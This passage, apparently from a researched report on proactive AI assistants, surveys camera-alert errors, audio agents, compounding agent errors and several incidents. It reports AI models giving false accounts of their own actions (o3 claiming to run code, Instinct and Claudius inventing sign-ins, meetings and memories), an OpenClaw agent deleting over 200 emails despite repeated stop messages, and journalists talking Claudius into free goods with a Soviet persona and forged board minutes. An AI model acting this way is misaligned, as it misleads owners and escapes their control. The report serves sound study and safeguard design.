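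A model's wrong answer becomes part of the conversation from which it writes the next one, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. This would explain why the missing log entry did so little to change Alexa's account. Giving a model access to the log is not enough if it can ignore the log and repeat its earlier claim.

Experiments have found the same weakness in simpler settings. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed account isn't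 necessarily honest.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school, instead of the method it had used.

In 2025, the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found behavior closer to the assistants' failures. The model had no tool for running code, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run programs and defended these false claims when users challenged it.

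Models may, however, have some real access to their own workings, and newer ones may have more. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted concepts into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That rate, achieved under favourable conditions, is far too low for a model's account to settle a dispute about somebody's private messages.

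An action log can record most of what these owners wanted to know, without relying on the model's introspection. Aten wanted to know which program had read his messages, and the Instinct user wanted to know how the assistant had signed in. Comparing the model's account with the log would show whether the account was false. It is much harder to record why a model judged that a conversation was worth a column, or that a moment was right for interrupting.

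### What the owner cannot see

A person may be unable to see that something happened, why it happened, or whose interest it served. With the Alexa light, anyone in the room could see the lamp, and only the cause was hidden. Aten could not see Muse reading his messages, and he found out only because it made a suggestion based on them. If Muse had read the same conversation but sent no notification, he would have had no reason to open the database. An assistant that interrupts less often therefore gives its owner fewer clues about what it reads.

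Operating systems can make access easier to see and control. Apple said in October that some developers had used Full Disk Access in ways that could put users at risk, and that it would add controls. IBTimes UK reports that a test version of macOS released on 16 November separated accessibility access from broader control of the device. But permissions that people had already granted stay in effect, so the change does little for someone who has forgotten what they allowed in September. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants developers to be able to block AI agents from their apps entirely. That would protect Signal's users even if they had misunderstood a permission screen.

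Ma reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed the invented bank balances on built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. A message sent to bring someone back to the app may also be useful to them, but it looks the same as one sent because they needed help. Even a complete log of the data Muse had read would not show which kind of message it was.

Outside companies can influence suggestions too. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a provider could steer a proactive assistant towards its own product by controlling only the text associated with that product. The provider had no access to the user's data and no extra permissions. The assistant was GPT-5, and six other language-model set-ups, one also based on GPT-5, played the users. In each of 144 test cases, a simulated user had a goal, some requirements and three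 options to choose from. The provider's option always met the core requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse than the alternatives on quality and cost.

The researchers ran every case with neutral text and again with manipulated text, keeping everything else the same. They measured how often the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option, which is a stricter measure than how often the assistant recommended it. The manipulated text increased how often users did so in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. In the first environment, the provider's product was chosen about 111 more times in 144 cases.

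Real people may be easier or harder to persuade than language models playing them, so these figures don't estimate what would happen to shoppers. The more worrying finding is probably that correctly connecting the product to the user's circumstances did more to make proposals work than adding detail. Someone who checked such a proposal could find that every statement about the product was true and that the assistant had used only permitted data. Wang and colleagues could see the influence because they compared the proposal with neutral text for the same case, but a person at home sees only one version of the suggestion.

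## Home cameras that mistake brake lights for a fire

The owner of a home camera can check an alert more easily than Aten could check Muse's explanation, because the camera keeps the video that triggered the alert. Kristi Buckley, a federal contractor in Houston, was at work when her Wyze camera sent an alert that her neighbour's house was on fire. She hurried out to a hallway in case she had to yell, and played the video. It showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* collected her case and several others in May 2026.

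### How a recording becomes an alert

Older home cameras sent a generic notice that something had moved. In newer ones, a model that can interpret images writes a sentence about what happened. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes how this works on Nest cameras. The camera starts recording when it detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle. Gemini then writes a short description for the notification and a longer one for the app. The owner may first see "Person seen", which the app later replaces with "Person rides bike outside". The system also describes some sounds, including breaking glass and gunshots, but only after something visible has started a recording.

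A detector with five fixed labels can confuse a dog with a person, but only a model that writes free text can mistakenly report a tornado. The alerts that owners have shared don't show how sure the model was.

| What was there | What the alert reported | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| A car's brake lights | The neighbour's house on fire | Wyze |
| A funnel-shaped reflection in a window | A tornado | Wyze |
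| A fat raccoon | A dark-coloured bear | Ring |
| A teenager's reflection in a glass door | Someone at the door | Blink |
| The owner sweeping in brown clothes | A brown bear | Blink |
| The owner standing up quickly on a screened porch | A person jumping off a roof | Blink |

In most of these cases, the model got the colour or shape roughly right but the situation wrong. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the newspaper that such models are astonishingly good at visual patterns but lack common sense. A wrong description can still be informative. Tauf Chowdhury, who received the bear alert on Long Island, doubted that it was a bear but worried that it might be a person of similar proportions.

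Vanessa Soderstrom, the Blink camera's owner in Florida, thought somebody was breaking in when she got the alert about the glass door. She was much less concerned by the time she got the one about a brown bear. There was no bear, but she would probably have reacted the same way if there had been.

A description can also be accurate but leave out the alarming part. William Dickey, a Blink customer in Maine, stood in front of his camera wearing a mask of Pennywise, the horror-film clown. The alert described a person standing on the porch and looking around.

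The makers do not dispute the errors. Dave Crosby, a co-founder of Wyze, said the descriptions are usually accurate and are improving with users' responses, but that the models still have billions of unique scenarios to learn. A spokesman for Ring, which Amazon owns, said descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that the company refines its model with customers' input. Neither gave an error rate. Buckley loves the camera, which can tell her that a bird is a blue jay, though it keeps reporting a fire that isn't there.

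### Why most fire alerts would be false

Crosby's claim and Buckley's experience are compatible, because a detector can classify nearly every event correctly even if most of its fire alerts are false. Suppose a camera records 50 events a day and a real fire occurs in its view once in ten years. The detector catches 99% of fires and wrongly reports a fire in one of every 10,000 other events.

The camera records 18,250 events a year and the detector classifies 99.99% of them correctly, so the owner gets about 1.8 false fire alerts a year. Real fires produce one alert every ten years, so about 5% of the fire alerts are real.

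In general, if *r* is the share of events that are fires, *d* the share of fires the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dr / (dr + f(1 − r)).

Here r is 1 in 182,500, which is far smaller than f, so the false alarms outnumber the real ones.

| Assumptions | False alerts per year | Real alerts per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
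| As above | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Detector catches every fire | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5% |
| One false alarm per 100,000 events | 0.18 | 0.1 | 35% |
| One fire in 100 years | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Catching the last 1% of fires would barely change this share. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could make only one false alarm in about 184,000 events. The assumed rate of one fire in ten years is also too high for most homes, though a camera that faces the street may see other people's fires too.

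The calculation spreads false alarms evenly across cameras, but some cameras probably produce many more than others. One pointed at a neighbour's parking space will repeatedly film brake lights at night, while one pointed at a garden wall may never report a fire. Buckley's alerts were therefore probably less reliable than the average for her model of camera. This uneven spread also makes the problem easier to fix, because moving one camera or correcting one recurring mistake could remove most of a household's false alarms.

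A 5% chance of fire is still worth an alert. By the rule for when to act, an alert is worthwhile if its benefit in a real fire is more than about 18 times the harm of a false one, and watching a clip takes less than a minute. Two false fire alerts a year would not bother many people. But the same camera may also report bears, burglars and tornadoes. If it watched for 20 such events, each with the same false-alarm rate, the owner would get about 36 false alerts a year and might well stop opening the clips.

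A model can make fewer of these errors if it accounts for how common things are in a given place. Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* relays an Australian owner's complaint that their Google cameras kept reporting raccoons. Australia has no wild raccoons, and the owner had given Gemini the location. The chance that an animal there was a raccoon was practically zero, so Gemini should have labeled even a very raccoon-like shape a cat. The cameras also described kangaroos and wallabies as people. In June, Google began letting owners give Gemini the names and types of their pets, which Google says reduces misidentifications. This probably works in much the same way, by giving the model information about which animals are likely to appear.

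### When a description starts an automation

Buckley watched the clip before she did anything about the fire. Since 27 May 2026, owners in Google's early-access programme have been able to set up automations that run without anyone checking the clip first. According to Google's release notes (2026), an owner describes an event in ordinary words, such as "Car door left open" or "Raccoon near trash bin", and chooses which cameras to use. The automation runs when Gemini judges that the event has occurred. Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026) gives the example of floodlights that come on when a raccoon is near the bins.

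Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* dates camera triggers for people, packages, animals and vehicles to December 2024. In May, Google expanded these triggers to almost anything a person can describe, including things the camera AI was known to get wrong. The Australian owner's cats could in principle have switched on floodlights meant for raccoons, although Google initially limited the feature to US English.

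These automations are only partly unprompted. The owner's rule sets what will happen, as with a preset alarm, but the model decides whether the condition is met. If the floodlights come on for a cat, the owner's rule was fine and the model misread the video. To find such an error, the owner needs to see the clip next to the record of the automation. Google keeps an automation history that household members with the right access can check.

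The supported actions include closing blinds, changing the thermostat, starting or stopping appliances, arming a security system, turning cameras on or off, and locking a compatible smart lock. Unlocking one is not on the list, which rules out some of the worst outcomes but not all of them. Suppose a family wants the living-room camera to switch off whenever their son Luke gets out of a car. If Gemini mistakes a stranger for Luke, it will turn off the camera as the stranger approaches the house.

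No public report appears to describe a mistaken camera description triggering a device. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the feature is recent and requires Google's more expensive home subscription, and few people would tell a newspaper about a minor error such as floodlights turning on for a cat. A superficially similar fault in September had a different cause. McNeal (2026), in *Google Home error warns users of movement even when they're at home*, reported that owners were getting floods of motion alerts about themselves. The sensors had detected movement correctly, but the system wrongly sent alerts while people were at home.

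According to Google's page on preview features, these triggers may take a minute or so to start an automation, and owners should not use them for anything time-sensitive or for safety and security. Other companies sell camera AI for those purposes. Morgan (2026), in *Arlo’s new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*, covers a September upgrade that the camera maker Arlo promotes as a way to respond quickly to break-ins and fires. Ring went further in January and let its cameras speak to people outside. KnowTechie's *Ring’s AI upgrades help cameras ignore the neighbor’s cat* describes spoken warnings that the camera issues while a human expert reviews the situation remotely. The expert can stop a mistaken response from escalating, but a courier may already have heard the warning by then.

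### Judging a whole house from its devices

An assistant can also look for problems in the state of a home's devices, without any video. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this on 4,400 cases. Some were snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, in which an anomaly might be a heater and an air conditioner running against each other. The rest were timed sequences of device changes, in which the model might have to notice a tap that had been running for too long. Half of all cases were normal. The researchers took the normal cases from recordings of real homes and from scenarios written by GPT-5, and created the anomalies by editing normal cases.

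The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Anomalies found in snapshots | False-alarm rate in snapshots | Anomalies found in sequences | False-alarm rate in sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

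Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most anomalies in sequences, largely because it flagged nearly everything. GPT-5 flagged far less and missed about half of the anomalies. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Showing the 2025 models a few worked examples raised their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, by 9.8 points on snapshots and 7.5 on sequences.

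Half the test cases were abnormal, which makes the alerts look far more reliable than they would be in a home. When GPT-5 flagged a snapshot in the test, it was right 92.6% of the time. But suppose an assistant with the same error rates checks a home every half hour, and one of the 1,440 checks in a month coincides with a real fault. It would raise about 79 false alarms that month and have a 69% chance of catching the fault, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. Many of the false alarms would be repeats, because a model that misjudges a normal state will probably do so again half an hour later if nothing has changed. The household would still need some way to tell the assistant that the state was fine.

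Finding a real anomaly was also easier than identifying the devices responsible. Zou and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of devices the model named correctly by the number that appeared in its answer, the correct answer, or both, so a perfect answer scores 1. The best average score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences. An assistant that only sends alerts can leave the owner to work out which device is at fault, but one that tries to fix the problem might correctly detect an anomaly and then turn off the wrong appliance.

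### Speech meant for somebody else

Microphones create a problem that cameras mostly don't, because speech can contain commands. An assistant may hear every word correctly and still be wrong to act, because the words came from a television or were meant for another person. Google has repeatedly worked on this problem in its speakers. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reported a June update to reduce accidental activations and filter out background speech. Four months later, *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reported a fix to stop Gemini from saying it had misunderstood commands nobody had given.

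*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) argues that audio agents now recognise speech much better than they decide what to do about it. Before an agent acts on speech, the speaker must have been addressing it and been entitled to give the command, and the agent must have heard the words correctly. If each condition has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only about 0.86. That may be enough for reading out the weather, but not for placing an order that is hard to cancel.

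Latif and colleagues tested this on recordings from smart glasses, in which the wearer sometimes spoke to the assistant and people nearby sometimes talked to each other. When the audio model Qwen2-Audio alone decided whether to act, it called a tool in response to 41.2% of the speech not meant for it. Requiring a confident transcript lowered this only to 36.5%, because the words were often clear. The researchers then added a separate step between the model and its tools, which chose whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent based on who was speaking, whether they were addressing the assistant and how risky the action was. This lowered the figure to 7.9%. It rose to 21.6% when the model used a transcript instead of the sound to judge whether somebody was addressing the assistant, since people often use the same words with each other as they would with an assistant.

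Valid commands from bystanders were harder to handle. In a second set of recordings, a different speaker gave the command, and the correct response was silence. The model alone stayed silent in 3.1% of these cases, and the version with the decision step did so in 65.8%. Even with that step, a guest who says "unlock the door" would fairly often get a response.

The main drawback of this improvement was that the agent asked more questions. With the decision step, it asked one in about a third of all recordings, including many in which nobody had spoken to it. It completed 84.6% of genuine requests if every question got a useful answer and 79.0% if only four in five did, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. If interrupting a bystander is counted as being as bad as a wrong low-risk action, the decision step was no better overall than the best prompt telling the model when to stay silent.

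Speakers also correct themselves. Somebody who says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" has given the right number, but an agent that acts at once will use fifty. Latif and colleagues studied this only in simulation, where an agent that acted immediately used the discarded words in 38.6% of risky requests that contained a correction. Waiting for the end of the sentence before risky actions lowered this to 2.4% and added 0.44 seconds to the average response. Waiting before every action removed the same errors but added 1.08 seconds. The numbers depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people speak, but waiting before risky actions almost certainly helps.

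### What more evidence costs

A short wait would probably have helped Buckley too. Brake lights usually go off or move away within a minute, but a house fire keeps burning. If the software had compared a second image taken 30 seconds later, it could have dropped most of these alerts. Latif and colleagues' general rule is to keep waiting as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the harm of the delay. For a parcel, waiting half a second does almost no harm. A fire, however, grows while the assistant waits, and Google's camera automations may already take a minute to start.

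A second sensor can filter out more false alarms, but it can also miss fires. Suppose the assistant acts only if a second sensor confirms the camera's report, and this sensor confirms 90% of real fires and 1% of the camera's false alarms. False activations then fall from 1.8 a year to about one in 55 years, and 83% of activations are for real fires. But the assistant fails to act on one in ten fires that the camera correctly reported.

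The two sensors also need to make different mistakes. A second camera pointed at the same car would record the same red light, so it would add little evidence of a fire. Brake lights do not set off a smoke detector, but one in Buckley's home would have detected a fire at her neighbour's house very late, if at all. Google's automations accept extra conditions, such as a time of day or everybody being away. These limit when a mistake can move a device, but they are not evidence of a fire.

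An assistant can use different delays for different actions. It could immediately send the clip with a description such as "red glow near the neighbour's house" and let the owner judge. It could also turn on an outside light at once, since a needless light does little harm. It could wait for the second image before stopping appliances or changing the heating. With the error rates assumed earlier, the household would avoid up to 18 needless shutdowns in ten years, but its appliances would run for another 30 seconds in the one real fire.

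## Small errors that accumulate in assistants running for weeks

Instinct, the assistant that gave a false account of how it had signed in to a website, also described a financial document that its user had never sent. Its founder explained that Instinct had invented a proper noun and then amplified the error through its own reasoning. The error continued because Instinct's next step started from the invented name, whereas a camera's error in mistaking brake lights for a fire usually ends with that clip.

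### How a guess becomes a premise

Whatever an agent writes, such as Alexa's explanation of the bedroom light, becomes part of the text it reads at the next step. Unless the software marks which is which, a name the model made up looks the same as one it copied from an email.

The steps might have run like this. A user asks whether "the figures" have arrived, and the model supplies a company name that would make sense of the question. It then adds a quarterly statement, which such a company could reasonably be expected to send, and describes the contents, including a plausible paragraph about revenue. Only the company name was a wild guess, but by the end nothing identifies it as one.

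Treating the guess as fact also makes the assistant overconfident. Suppose the guess is right 70% of the time, and the conclusion is 99% likely to be true if the guess is right but false if the guess is wrong. The conclusion is then true 69% of the time, but a model that takes the guess as given will estimate 99%. In the earlier payment example, an assistant should ask before paying at 69% but pay without asking at 99%.

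Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this compounding uncertainty. They note that an agent usually leaves no record of its assumptions, so nobody can challenge them. They partly blame how developers test agents. The database tasks in AgentBench, a widely used test, compare the final state of a table with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that looked it up. In other tests, an agent that spends extra turns checking may hit the step limit and score nothing.

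### Why the average error rate says little

Small error rates add up even when one error doesn't lead to another. If an assistant gets each action right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − pⁿ. At 99.5% accuracy and 40 actions a day, that chance is 18% over a day and 75% over a week. To lower the weekly chance to 5%, the assistant could average only one error in about 5,500 actions.

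When one error can cause others, two assistants with the same average accuracy can have very different patterns of errors. At 99.5% accuracy, an assistant that takes 280 actions a week makes 1.4 errors a week on average. If the errors are independent, about three weeks in four contain at least one, usually just one or two. If each initial mistake instead causes six more and the average is still 1.4, only about 18% of weeks contain errors, but those weeks contain at least seven. The second assistant would seem more reliable for most of the month, and an owner who tried it for a week would probably see nothing wrong.

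Memory can stretch such a run over months, because the assistant reads a stored mistake back as a fact. Let *w* be the number of false notes in its memory. Each day it adds *e* new ones by ordinary error, each existing false note leads to *g* more, and checks remove a share *c*. The daily change is

e + (g − c)w.

If c is larger than g, the number of false notes settles at e/(c − g). If g is larger, the number grows faster and faster. The table assumes that one new false note appears every ten days and that, where notes spread, each false note produces another every 20 days.

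| What happens to false notes | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| They neither spread nor get corrected | 3 | 9 |
| They spread, and nobody corrects them | 7 | 160 |
| As above, with half as many new errors | 3 | 80 |
| They spread, and checks remove 10% a day | 1.6 | 2 |

These rates are invented, and somebody would notice the errors long before the 160th false note. But the difference between the last two rows probably holds more widely. A more accurate model slows the growth in false notes, and regular correction can stop it.

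A check helps only if it draws on something other than the original mistake. In the earlier example of Ana's son and the nut allergy, the shopping list and the school kitchen's records would both appear to confirm the allergy, because both came from the false note. Asking his parents would settle it. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, saw staff make a simple correction of this kind at a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that the café's AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

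### A meeting that never happened and a rule nobody applied

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so Claudius kept notes on things such as balances and expected cash flow.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. The employee's correction should have ended this, but outside corrections don't work if the model rejects them.

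The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes a meeting, which never took place, with Anthropic's security staff, who had supposedly told it that somebody had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. Claudius gave staff this explanation and returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or exactly how it ended, but the recovery seems to have involved another false memory. Somebody who watched only Claudius's behaviour would have thought the problem was over.

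An assistant could also reach a correct conclusion and then fail to stick to it. An employee questioned Claudius's 25% discount for Anthropic staff because they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but offered them again within days.

A newer model had similar trouble in 2026. Luna, an agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a San Francisco shop in April, wrote an attendance policy for its staff, then lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

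The policy was still in storage, since Luna found it when told to look, but nothing brought it up when it applied. A friendly "no stress" is a good reply to one late arrival. The problem appears only when such decisions add up, as they did when a scheduling agent in Electric Elves postponed a meeting almost 50 times. A simple counter outside the model could have shown Luna the policy after the third late shift.

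Sources disagree about how lenient Luna was. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, says that Luna responded to 27 late arrivals with nothing firmer than "no worries". The Next Web reports that Luna spent months before the dismissal issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. If both are right, they must describe different employees or periods.

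The problem continued after Luna moved to Claude Fable 5. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), an employee told Luna in July that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". The log entry may do more damage than Luna's kind reply, because anyone who later checks the attendance record, including Luna, will find no problem.

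### Three weeks in a newsroom

Other people can also move an assistant away from its purpose, even without a faulty note or invented name. In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a version of Claudius at the *Wall Street Journal* and told it to make a profit. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors. Customers paid on trust and Stern had to log the stock, so the agent learned about its shop mostly from what people told it.

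The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

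After a week, Anthropic replaced Claudius with a version running on Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then sent it a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended Seymour's approval powers and all profit-making. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

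Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify the case as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent moves away from its intended role over repeated interaction, and describe a gradual departure from the profit goal over three weeks. Stern's account only partly supports this. The Soviet persona took many messages to develop, but there were two versions of the agent and two separate collapses. In each collapse, prices fell to zero after somebody invoked a specific false authority.

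The remedy depends on whether the agent's long history caused the failure. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up, making it more likely to lose track of its goals and priorities. If so, a shorter history or regular reminders of the goal should help. If the forged minutes would have fooled a fresh copy of the agent too, those measures would do little, and the agent would need a way to confirm who sits on the board. Showing the same documents to a fresh copy would be an easy way to find out.

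The journalists were trying to break the agent, and Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than those it offers the public. Their three weeks with the agent are therefore poor evidence of how fast an ordinary assistant would drift. But a personal assistant that sells things or answers messages also deals with people whose interests differ from its owner's, and a persistent buyer could push it into a lower price without being a skilled tester.

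### What later runs changed

Later versions of the shop at Anthropic's own offices did much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic considers requiring it to follow procedures one of the most useful changes. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

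That requirement interrupts the process that probably affected Instinct, because the model must look up a price instead of basing an order on a guess. The second phase was not a controlled experiment, however. Anthropic changed the model, instructions and tools during it, and its staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Adding another agent, Seymour, as a supervisor was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots.

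The two agents could also amplify each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night, with Seymour announcing "eternal transcendence" and an infinite sales pipeline, and Claudius congratulating it. Each message responded to the one before, and neither agent had any news from the shop to bring them back to the subject. Smaller errors could also slip through. One of Seymour's business updates gives a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should be $12,350.80. The $63.55 error seems to have had no consequences, but a model that read the update later would have had no reason to redo the subtraction. Ordinary software could recalculate such figures each time.

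Newer models can keep a simulated business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes another Andon Labs test, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year over many millions of tokens (word fragments). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version in August with the highest average balance, $11,182.

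Luna's real shop has not made a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had just over $60,000 left of its $100,000 and had taken in about $20,000. Entrepreneur reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, but it may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. Either way, rent and the cost of the AI itself account for much of the spending, so the balance is weak evidence of accumulated errors. The attendance record is better evidence because it shows the same small misjudgement repeated many times.

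Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a more general version of the required check. Their software examines each action beforehand and blocks it if a required detail is missing, the agent cannot confirm the current state, or nobody has approved a serious commitment. The agent then asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check or hands the matter to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the action was authorised. If the shortfall in usability consisted of needless stops and the same rates applied to all 40 of an assistant's daily actions, its owner would be interrupted three to ten times a day. It would make more sense to apply the check only to payments, outgoing messages and anything the assistant is about to write into its long-term memory.

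### A dispatch bot that kept sending technicians

Errors can also accumulate when an agent repeats one mistake. In early 2018, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 194*, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot sent far too many technicians into the field. Wang and colleagues report that it continued while staff tried to stop it. The evidence is thin, because the database describes both the failure to stop the bot and the cost of millions as alleged, and the only report it lists for the case, *Report 1621*, is a 2020 Medium post titled "A Lesson Worth $11 Million".

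If the bot sent one unnecessary technician every ten minutes and staff took six hours to stop it, it would have ordered 36 unnecessary visits. The cost would grow even if the bot had stored nothing false and had not become worse at its job. Cancelling the later visits might save some money, but the first technicians would already have driven out.

Staff could have limited this damage without knowing why the bot was wrong. Suppose the company normally needed at most 20 visits an hour. Software outside the bot could hold any visits beyond that until a person approved them, even if the bot failed to follow every instruction to stop. A real storm might push demand over the limit and delay some repairs, so someone would have to be available to raise the limit.

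## An inbox deleted while its owner tried to stop the agent

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she was following her OpenClaw agent from her phone when it began clearing out her email inbox. She told it to stop several times, but it kept going until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues. The staff who could not stop the dispatch bot had the same problem, but Yue left a much better record of it.

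Several things failed, and they need different remedies. Yue's rule that the agent should ask first existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Her stop messages did not interrupt the running process. The agent could also delete emails, which matters most if nobody can recover them.

### The instruction to ask first

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and transcribes her screenshot. Yue had asked the agent to check this inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier conversation to make room when a session outgrows the model's context window. Yue concluded that her instruction was lost during compaction. If so, the model had a half-finished clean-up in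 its context and no instruction to wait before finishing it.

This would explain why she learned so little from weeks of success. A small inbox may never have filled the context window, so her trial probably never included the step that failed.

But the evidence is incomplete. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent afterwards told Yue it remembered the rule and had violated it, which, taken literally, contradicts her explanation. This is weak evidence, because her complaint had presumably put the rule back into the conversation by then, and models readily give plausible accounts of actions they have no record of. Yue's own account suggests a more serious alternative. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted all the "be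 proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. A leftover instruction to be proactive could have outweighed her rule even if the rule was still in the conversation.

The most likely explanation is still that the instruction was lost when the agent's history was compressed. Reading the compressed history would largely settle the question, since the model could not have followed an instruction that was no longer in its context.

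On either account, the rule was only what Wang and colleagues call a request to the model, as was Robb's instruction to Muse about pickups. After the incident, the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. A saved rule is more likely to survive the next compaction, but it is still a request that the model can fail to follow.

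Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed to read her email but not change it. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, no matter what it forgot. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the eggs Operator bought, arguing that an agent that could only report would have returned a list.

### Why her stop messages did not work

At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent ran commands with notes such as "Nuclear option" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

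OpenClaw had a stop command that bypassed the model. If a message consisted entirely of a recognised word, the surrounding software aborted the run. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made just after the incident, shows that until then the software recognised only single words, such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". Any person would have understood Yue's three messages, but none of them was on the list. A plain "stop" would probably have ended the run. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her this command was built in.

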